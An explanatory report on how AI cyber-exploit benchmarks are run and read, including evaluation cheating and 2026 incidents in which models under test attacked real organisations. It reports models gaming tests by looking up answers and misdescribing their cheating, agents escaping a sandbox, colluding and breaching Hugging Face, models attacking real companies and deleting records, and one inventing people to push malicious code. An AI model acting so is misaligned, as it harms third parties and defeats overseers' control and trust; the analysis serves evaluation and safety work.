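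AISI reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a result. To its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated its published scores, though it can't rule out a case that its reviewers missed. CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read them all, so it gave AI reviewers a list of known cheats for each benchmark, with examples. People then confirmed the cases of successful cheating (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*).

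Evaluators need to examine the commands a model ran, because asking the model about cheating is not enough. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time, and some described it as allowed. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating.

It isn't clear whether more capable models try to cheat more often. AISI saw no such trend, but five models are too few to settle the question. CAISI's *Background* page cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who gave models impossible versions of common tests and found that stronger models generally cheated more. Stronger models may also be better at making a cheat work. Of the models CAISI ran on Cybench, only GPT-5 and o3 managed to look up an answer. Any such difference makes comparisons unfair, because a model that sticks to the intended task can rank below one that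 cheats.

Looking something up isn't always cheating, though. A criminal attacking last year's photo viewer can search for a published exploit, so a test of that threat might reasonably let the model do the same. But a model that copies a walkthrough hasn't shown that it could exploit a flaw nobody has written about, which OpenAI's Critical level requires.

### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security reported a particularly clear case of solution contamination in a test of Kimi K3, which it ran with Inspect, AISI's free evaluation software. The test machine's network filter blocked most of the web but allowed sites that supply software packages, as well as GitHub, where programmers share code. According to Frontier's account, quoted in *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026), Kimi tested its connection,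 found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official repository and read the solution from the files.

Frontier and AISI disagreed about who was at fault. Frontier called the opening a leak in the sandbox and said it hadn't meant to allow internet access. AISI replied that users are responsible for configuring Inspect (Ticong, 2026, *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*). A Bloomberg story in Insurance Journal (2026) adds that AISI took no part in the test and said Frontier had offered no evidence for its claims. The run was separate from AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, so it doesn't cast doubt on those scores.

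Kimi went only where the filter let it go, although some headlines called the episode a breakout. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* rightly treats the episode as a failure to protect the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's agents had gone much further in July, when they broke into another company's systems and took answers to ExploitGym.

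The run is weak evidence for the claim by Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, that Kimi lacked the guardrails of other models. GPT-5 had looked up answers in CAISI's tests, and AISI lists searching the internet for solutions among the common cheats by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Frontier warns more convincingly that if one model finds such an opening, others with the same access may have used it unnoticed, in which case their pass rates would partly measure the network setup. Frontier advises evaluators to block all connections by default and to check the commands and network traffic behind a score.

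### Answers in the training data

A model can also learn the answers before the test begins. Developers train models on web text, which can include competition walkthroughs, published exploits and a benchmark's own files. If someone posts an exploit for the photo viewer and a model trains on that page, the model may reproduce the posted method when an evaluator later asks for an exploit, even if it could not have worked one out itself.

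Changing the details of a task helps only a little against leaked answers. A model given a new flag in ExploitGym may still have memorised how to reach it. In 2024, Irregular's *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites* recommended randomising parts of a task, but warned that models might still recognise the task.

A more reliable method is to use tasks that are newer than the model's training data, as Anthropic did with recently attacked smart contracts and OpenAI with V8 flaws from the summer of 2026. But this protection ends when a developer trains a new model on more recent text, so evaluators have to keep finding new tasks, and successive models face different tests. Even when a task is newer than the training data, an agent with internet access can look up a recently posted walkthrough.

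Private tasks avoid some of these problems. AISI keeps its set of small hacking tasks private, and CAISI adds private tasks to the public ones in its version of CVE-Bench. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, launched a wider programme in July 2026 that tests models on data they have never seen. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with image interpretation, not hacking. But outsiders can't check private tasks for mistakes. CVE-Bench had loopholes even though anyone could inspect the public version, and similar loopholes in a private benchmark might last longer.

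### Scores that are too low

Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability. Poor elicitation is dangerous in a safety test because a developer may mistake the resulting low score for a lack of skill and release the model with too few safeguards.

Refusals can lower scores because scoring programs usually count them as failures, and some models refused ExploitGym tasks even with the filters off. Broken tools can also lower scores. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 test transcripts that found both refusals and faults in how the models used their tools. The harness also affects scores, as Claude Fable 5's results on Endor Labs' patching tasks showed.

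UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of token limits in more detail. About 8 percent of its small hacking tasks were solved only by runs that had used at least 10 million tokens, and some needed 50 million. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated company network, with a token limit below 30 million.

A token limit affects the longest tasks most, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task uses thousands of tokens, and an hour-long task uses millions. When AISI raised the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, the longest task the best models could complete 80 percent of the time went from about 2 hours of human work to about 14.

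Low token budgets can also hide how fast models are improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time from eight months to five. AISI therefore wants evaluators to publish scores at a range of budgets. If scores are still rising at the largest budget tested, the final score is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

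The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of writing a working exploit each time it tries, and one attempt doesn't affect the next. Its chance of at least one success is then:

- 10 percent in one attempt
- 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, in ten attempts
- 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent, in thirty attempts

The most relevant figure depends on the attack. Someone writing an exploit for the photo viewer can try thirty times on their own computer and send out only the version that works. An intruder in a company's network may get one chance before an alarm goes off. A test that allows a single attempt can therefore make a model look much less useful to the exploit writer than it is.

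### Models that recognise the test

A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly. Evidence of this from exploit tests is scarce. CAISI and AISI searched their cyber transcripts for cheating, not deliberate failure, so their findings don't show whether models did this.

The closest evidence from cyber tests concerns the opposite error, in which a model takes a real system for a simulated one. ComplexDiscovery recounts Anthropic's review of tests in which the company's models had reached real systems by mistake. Models that had been told they were in a simulation kept reasoning as if they were, despite signs that the systems were real. The newest model in the review realised that it had reached a real system and stopped. A model that believes it is in a test may therefore be more willing to attack, and its score could overstate what it would do against a real target. The score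 would still fairly measure what the model can do, which is what most exploit tests are for.

### What evaluators should do and report

CAISI has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on many of these problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026. It covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results, for both language models and agents. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, CAISI asks evaluators to publish confidence intervals or standard errors, which show how far chance could have moved a score. CAISI also asks them to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what they tested.

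In July, a network of ten members, including the UK, the US and the European Union, built on that draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* asks evaluators to:

- define what they want to measure before they start, and explain why the chosen test measures it
- record the model version, the company hosting it, the settings and the number of attempts
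- state whether safeguards were on, and describe any attempt to get around them
- keep full logs and search them for cheating, refusals and faults
- compare an AI judge's decisions with those of people on a sample of answers
- report how uncertain the results are, along with any sign that the model recognised the test

The network also warns against adjusting prompts and settings on the same tasks that produce the final score. If an evaluator tries twenty prompts and reports the best result, that result will be partly due to luck. As a starting point, the network suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for adjustments and keeping the rest for the final measurement.

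Reserving 20 to 30 percent of tasks for the final score is hard with a small benchmark. Cybench has 40 tasks, so the final score would rest on only 8 to 12. If a model solved 5 out of 10, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24 to 76 percent. Evaluators who reserve tasks this way need much larger sets or must accept very imprecise results.

The network's document formally excludes tests of agents, though it says many of its practices apply to them and refers readers to the NIST draft and other guides. Nearly all serious exploit tests use agents, so the document gives the least help with harnesses and network settings, where several of the worst errors arise. It also leaves out studies of uplift, meaning how much a model helps a person do a task. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a separate draft on that subject, opened for comment in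 November, by which time NIST was calling the centre CAISSI.

Full openness is harder for exploit tests than for most other tests, because the log of a successful run may contain a working exploit. The network asks evaluators to keep their logs but doesn't ask them to publish them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, tells evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse. Outsiders may therefore have to trust the evaluator that a success was genuine. But evaluators can still publish the token budget, the number of attempts and the number of runs they rejected for cheating, since none of these would help an attacker.

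## Do the scores track exploitation in the real world?

Suppose one model solves 40 percent of an exploit test and another solves 10 percent. The most cautious conclusion is that the first model would also write exploits better outside the test. A bolder reader might expect it to succeed about 40 percent of the time against software that people use today, with the usual defences running, and another reader might expect more break-ins if the model's developer releases it.

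Scores could track real-world exploitation by ranking models correctly, predicting how often they succeed, or predicting harm, and each claim needs its own evidence. Tests seem to rank models correctly when the gap between them is large. The best models can also exploit up-to-date software, but a model's test percentage can't be read as its real-world success rate. There is little evidence that higher scores lead to more harm.

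### Do tests rank models correctly?

One way to check a ranking is to run the same models on real, current software and see whether the order holds. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, in which Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. Anthropic then grades the worst crash on a five-tier scale, where the top tier is complete control of the program's execution.

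| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 (full control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 (each) | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

The ten programs that Mythos Preview took over were fully patched, so it wasn't reusing flaws that were already fixed. Mythos Preview also beat Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym, with 157 successes to 15. As on ExploitBench, the gap between models was much wider for full control than for lesser crashes.

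Anthropic ran its own models in both comparisons, so the agreement between the two results is not an independent check. The comparisons also cover only a few models from one company.

Another of Anthropic's comparisons had a more dramatic result but is less useful here, because it is itself a benchmark and can't show whether benchmarks match results elsewhere. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. Mythos Preview wrote 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 more attempts, whereas Opus 4.6 had written two exploits in several hundred attempts. Like Anthropic's later Firefox test of Mythos 5.1, this one used patched flaws outside a complete browser.

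Rankings are less dependable when models' scores are close. GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on ExploitGym's kernel tasks but worse overall, so the better choice for an attacker would depend on the target. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026), a review of research on hacking agents, warns that the benchmarks aren't directly comparable because their tasks, harnesses and definitions of success differ. A small lead on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model would do better against a different kind of target.

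### What did Mythos Preview find, and who checked it?

Zero-days are good evidence of real skill because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about. According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser when a user told it to. In one browser, it combined four flaws to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. It also gained full control of a FreeBSD file server remotely, without logging in.

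Some of Mythos Preview's best-known finds were much less dangerous. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines but not take them over. The team thought a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg would be hard to exploit. The model also found a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

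The search also took a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, which cost Anthropic under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. An estimate of an attacker's costs should therefore cover the whole search.

In April, over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic could publish few details. It hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89 percent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 percent.

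Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports a larger check. By then the company had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and Anthropic itself in a few cases, assessed 1,752 of the 6,202:

- 1,587 of them (90.6 percent) were real flaws
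- 1,094 of them (62.4 percent) were real and deserved a high or critical rating

Most of the flaws the model reported were real, but about three in ten of those were less severe than it had estimated, a worse record than the April sample suggested.

Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 further high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The partners reported these totals themselves. They know their code well, but they also received free use of the model.

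Nearly all of these numbers count flaws, not exploits, so they are good evidence that Mythos Preview can find flaws in important software but much weaker evidence that it can exploit them. One exception is wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. The model wrote an exploit for it that would have let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers have since fixed the flaw.

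The Firefox figures have the same limitation. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview in its Firefox 150 release, after fixing 22 found by Opus 4.6 in Firefox 148. But Expert Insights' *Claude Mythos Finds 271 New Firefox Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that Mozilla's advisory credits Claude on only three entries in the public catalogue of flaws. The counts of 271 and three could both be right, because one entry can cover many bugs and minor bugs may not get an entry. Neither count shows how many of the 271 flaws an attacker could have used.

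### Were Mythos Preview's abilities overstated?

Critics accused Anthropic of exaggerating almost as soon as it announced Claude Mythos. Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026) quotes Schneier, a well-known security expert, calling the launch "very much a PR play". He complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically, but he also described AI systems as already "superhumanly good" at finding, exploiting and patching flaws.

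Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who objected that outsiders couldn't test the model and that it was unclear under what conditions it had found the flaws and how much people had helped. This complaint was fair in early April, but later evidence has partly answered it. AISI found a significant improvement on multi-step attacks in its own tests, and outside firms checked hundreds of the flaws. Carlini and colleagues also described their method, in which the model works alone after a short instruction to look for a flaw. But in other experiments Anthropic's researchers built extra software to help the model turn flaws into exploits, so the model's results don't all reflect the same amount of human preparation.

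By May, some critics had moved from doubting Mythos Preview's skill to doubting its consequences. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an unnamed person who said that the model could find more than earlier models with less careful instructions. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, said it could scan large amounts of code quickly and helped experienced staff reduce false alarms. These improvements are useful, but they fall well short of the unstoppable hacking ability that some coverage described.

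The critics also had an awkward comparison to point to. GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks, and its launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and gave two reasons why the models had looked so similar:

- Some of the tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. The version that partners received in April was much stronger.
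- Many of the benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

To compare the models, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and measured how far ahead each model was of the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly the better exploit writer.

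This index can help show whether Mythos Preview stood out on tests, but it can't show that the tests track real exploitation, because it consists only of tests. Much of the jump came from four of them: ExploitGym, ExploitBench, SCONE-bench and AISI's simulated networks. Mythos Preview also led on AISI's networks, which are the most independent of the four because Anthropic was involved in the other three.

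Epoch AI also compared the scores with bug-finding records, but the jump in recorded flaws can't show whether the scores track real-world exploitation, because Project Glasswing paid for so much extra searching. The startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. If so, earlier models could have found those flaws too, although recognising a flaw is much easier when somebody has already picked out the right code.

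Mythos Preview did seem to help sort real flaws from false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's skill at writing exploits is part of the reason, because exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real. Exploit scores may therefore predict how useful a model is to defenders as well as to attackers.

Comparisons with human experts are mostly informal. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that in under three weeks frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Epoch AI warns that Anthropic's partners aren't neutral. AISI's timed tasks compare models with experts more carefully, but they use small, artificial targets.

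In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to the charge that he had been too alarmist in a video for 80,000 Hours. He put himself at "50/50" on the question, but argued that the less impressive results came from benchmarks with limited aims. Epoch AI was more confident, judging that Mythos' abilities were more than hype and that making them widely available would force defenders to patch much faster. But its review doesn't settle whether a given score predicts a given number of real exploits, because it had good outcome data for only one release.

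### Can a score predict success against defended software?

The first problem with treating a score as a success rate is that some of the tasks may be impossible. Mythos Preview succeeded on 17.5 percent of ExploitGym's tasks, but the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60 to 70 percent of the flaws can be exploited at all, even with mitigations off. On that estimate, the model exploited roughly 27 percent of the exploitable flaws.

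In the OSS-Fuzz runs, the same model took full control at only 10 of about 7,000 entry points. This is consistent with the ExploitGym result, because ExploitGym supplies a known flaw and an input that triggers it, while many of the 7,000 entry points may have had no serious flaw to find. An attacker who starts without either will usually succeed much less often than the benchmark suggests.

Other test conditions both raise and lower the score. Only 29 percent of Mythos Preview's ExploitGym successes still worked with standard mitigations on, but the time limit and the single attempt at an assigned flaw lowered its score.

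OpenAI has since produced far more exploits for current software than Anthropic reported in April. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) describes an experiment in mid-October with an unreleased cybersecurity model. Agents searched the Linux kernel for flaws, tried to reproduce each one in a sandbox, and then tried to exploit it. The results were:

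| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws | 2,308 |
| Flaws reproduced in a running system | 1,724 |
| Exploits that leak information | 291 |
| Exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine | 948 |

The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 exploits. In June, OpenAI had reported 24 such exploits from GPT-5.5-Cyber. The increase reflects a different system and probably a much larger budget as well as a better model, so it doesn't represent a fortyfold gain in skill.

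The exploits worked on a commonly used version of Linux, which makes them better evidence than success on old software. But they are limited because each one needs an attacker who can already run programs on the machine. Before OpenAI reports a flaw to the kernel's maintainers, security researchers review the exploit, patch and severity rating. This review should catch many errors, but OpenAI runs it itself.

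The 948 exploits amount to 55 percent of the reproduced flaws, and GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5 percent on ExploitGym. The two percentages could easily be close by chance, because the agents concentrated on parts of the kernel that an attacker could reach and would want to attack, while ExploitGym covers many other programs. The similarity therefore doesn't prove that the benchmark predicts real success, even if GPT-6 Cyber was the model in the October run.

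Browsers offer a test against stronger defences. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model* (2026) reports that the security company XBOW built a complete Chrome exploit in six days with help from a publicly available model. The exploit combined three flaws, which Google has since fixed, to run code on a Windows computer. A perfect run on ExploitBench gives an attacker control of only roughly one browser tab. The Chrome exploit shows that AI can contribute to a full attack on well-defended software, but because XBOW's experts took part, it doesn't show that the model could have done this alone. Exploit scores normally measure a model working without expert help.

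There is much less evidence about software that people are actively defending. Even AISI's hardened Zero Energy network, which newer models have beaten, had nobody watching for intruders. Agents have also broken into real organisations during tests that went wrong. This is evidence of ability, but a few accidents aren't enough to estimate a success rate.

Practitioners raise the same concern about newer tests. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, reviews an index from Booz Allen, a US defence contractor. Part of the index measures how far a model can get in taking over a Windows network. In the second round, Mythos and GPT-6 Astra reliably reached the objective, and three other models, including the open model GLM-5.2, occasionally did. Sanabria thinks the network resembles many real victims' systems, but assumes that the models faced no defenders or security controls.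 He also objects that the index leaves out costs, since an attack that costs tens of thousands of dollars might not interest most criminals. OpenAI's Linux run partly addresses the cost objection, at least for attackers who need a single exploit and can find one without paying for the whole search.

### AI-written exploits in real attacks

By December 2026, investigators had found a few clear cases of attackers using AI to develop exploits. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, reported that it had for the first time seen attackers use a zero-day exploit it believed they had developed with AI. A criminal group planned to attack many victims with it. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the extra login step after a password, in a popular tool for managing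 computers. The criminals' own mistakes probably interfered with their plan, and the tool's maker has released a patch.

By autumn, some attackers no longer needed a person to write or launch each exploit. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attacker's server that Google's analysts found exposed to the internet. It held a system of AI agents that studied newly released patches to find flaws in popular web applications, then wrote and ran exploits. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the work without a human in the loop. The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

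*Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026) also reports that suspected China-linked hackers used AI agents to exploit a zero-day flaw in medical-imaging software and gain full control of a university server. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, then added the flaw to its list of those that attackers are known to use (The Hacker News, *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day*, 2026). *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes what appears to be the same attack and says it followed a day of failed attempts to break in. A benchmark that allowed only one short attempt could easily have recorded a failure.

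AI hacking tools are spreading faster than these few cases suggest. On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had been using ARTEX, an AI penetration-testing tool, since at least August against organisations in finance, government, healthcare and other sectors. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that researchers found 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed online, most of which first appeared after GitHub removed the tool. The number of panels is a rough measure of interest in the tool, not of attacks, and some owners may be legitimate testers.

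Using such a tool also doesn't mean that AI wrote an exploit. Markovic reports that the tools can find and exploit simple flaws, but that intrusions still rely on stolen login details and unpatched systems. The tools mainly make attacks faster and easier to repeat, and they leave traces that help defenders detect them. Many AI-generated exploits advertised as working don't work at all.

Nobody can reliably count the attacks in which AI wrote the exploit. Investigators often can't tell from the finished code whether a person or a model wrote it, and Google found the automated system only because its operator had left a server exposed. Careful attackers are less likely to appear in the data, so the known cases probably underestimate how common these attacks are and how skilled the attackers are.

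### Do higher scores lead to more harm?

The amount of exploitation did rise in 2026, as the models improved. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026, and Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, summarises its figures:

| | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
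| Flaws that attackers exploited | 127 | 141 |
| Average per month | about 11 | about 18 |
| Exploited flaws that Google rates high risk | 28 | 75 |
| Zero-days exploited per month | 8 | 11 |

Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August alone, but Google saw them exploit only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation came from flaws that already had patches. They raise the possibility that attackers are using AI to study patches and public reports, but the data don't establish what caused the growth. Disclosures also doubled between January and August, so attackers had more flaws to choose from whether or not AI wrote their exploits.

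Figures from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, look more reassuring. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the rate for all flaws in the first half of the year. VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only one of the 126 publicly catalogued flaws found by Project Glasswing. Patrick Garrity, the researcher behind the figures, thinks that, so far, AI is more likely to help defenders strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first.

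But Garrity's data record who found a flaw, while an exploit score measures what someone can do with it. If a person finds a flaw and a criminal's AI writes the exploit, the case doesn't count among VulnCheck's 14. Secrecy should also keep the rate low for Glasswing's flaws, because Anthropic keeps most details private until a patch exists. By 22 May, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

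Attackers can quickly exploit a flaw once it is disclosed. Hacktron AI, an automated research agent, found a serious flaw in remote-access software from the company BeyondTrust. Google saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. As far as anyone knows, the AI only found the flaw, so the case is a poor guide to whether exploit scores predict harm.

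Many attackers don't need a good exploit writer. Sanabria argues that old flaws still work well for criminals, who won't do extra work unless they have to. In mid-September he wrote that zero-day use had not increased, but Google's figures two weeks later showed that it had. His broader point still holds up fairly well, since Google says that attackers continue to get in with stolen passwords and through unpatched systems. For this kind of attack, a model that can send convincing emails or sort through stolen passwords might do more damage than one that excels at ExploitGym.

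Exploit tests also concentrate on software that isn't the most common target. Content management systems, the programs that run websites, accounted for 163 of the nearly 500 exploited flaws VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026, while operating systems accounted for 44. Neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench includes web applications, so a model could score badly on both and still help someone break into thousands of websites.

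Access to a model matters as much as its ability. An attacker who can't get past the limits on the strongest models may have to use a weaker open one. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning. Inexperienced criminals could therefore be very dangerous with the model, but only if they can get it to help them. The lack of a catastrophe after its limited release, or after GPT-5.5's wider one, is thus weak evidence that the scores were misleading.

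Researchers rarely know which models attackers used, which makes it hard to test whether scores predict harm. The exposed server that Google found was connected to several models, some run by leading developers and others on the attacker's own machines. Even in that case, the published account doesn't identify which models wrote the exploits that worked.

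## How have exploit tests reached real systems, and what have evaluators changed?

AI agents have broken into real systems during evaluations as well as when used by criminals. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AISI disclosed that models had attacked outside organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Evaluators had given the models a routine task, usually to retrieve a flag from a simulated target, and the models looked for it in places they were never meant to go.

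| | OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Tests built by Irregular | AISI's range test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, but the models got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Developers' cyber filters | Off | Off | Off |
| When it happened | July 2026 | From January 2026 | 25 to 28 July 2026 |
| Who was affected | Hugging Face, a few other services and OpenAI itself | Several companies | An open-source project and people connected with it |
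| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular, in later reviews | AISI's security team |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym on several of its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never planned to release. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) explained that it had left off the filters it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to be able to install software packages but not use the internet. They got online anyway and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

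The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also used accounts on four other services and compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, and the company connected its models to the attack the next day. The Decoder reports that at least a week had passed since the first problematic behaviour, and that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI.

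OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in late May one of its teams saw agents communicating with each other and reaching the internet without permission during training. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage in an internal service. The security team repaired it, but the people leading that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating, and the cyber tests resumed.

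METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI initially said that the agents were trying to get the answers to ExploitGym, but the reviewers concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. Many agents could already produce the right flag by cheating, but they predicted that a judge would reject it because they hadn't used the assigned flaw. OpenAI's version of the benchmark didn't include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

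The missing check also affects comparisons between models. If OpenAI used the same scoring program for its published ExploitGym results, it counted every captured flag, which is a looser standard than the benchmark's creators use.

### Tests built by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had found three cases, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three involved capture-the-flag tasks in environments built by Irregular. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open.

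The effects differed from case to case:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model went on to enter that company's database.
- An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

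Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a real target. The July search had missed a whole set of records. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from both training and testing and found no other case as serious. It also disclosed that in the Opus 4.7 attack, the model had deleted some of the company's records.

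Other developers' models had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had exploited a real website whose name matched a fictional target. The model had been wrongly told that it was offline. OpenAI (2026) says that Irregular had found no effects beyond the site's own data. Meta confirmed a similar case soon afterwards.

*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributed all three companies' cases to the same fault and said that no issues remained open. Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected other clients. The known cases are therefore a minimum, and victims can't be relied on to report any others, since some known victims never noticed.

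### AISI's range test

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It gave the agents live internet access and arranged for the developers' filters to be off. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is about one run in five, compared with one in 35 for Sol. The gap is large, but some of the runs weren't independent, because agents found and reused things that earlier agents had left online.

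In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The model also sent messages and files to real people, some of them harmful. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that several attempts had nearly succeeded and that people's vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

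On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The activity had started on 25 July.

### What caused the incidents

OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox that the company had tested beforehand, by finding flaws that the testing had missed. At Irregular, nothing blocked the models because there was an open connection that neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew about. A simple check before each test should have revealed it. AISI had deliberately given its agents the access they used. It says none of them tried to break out of the sandbox, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the incident.

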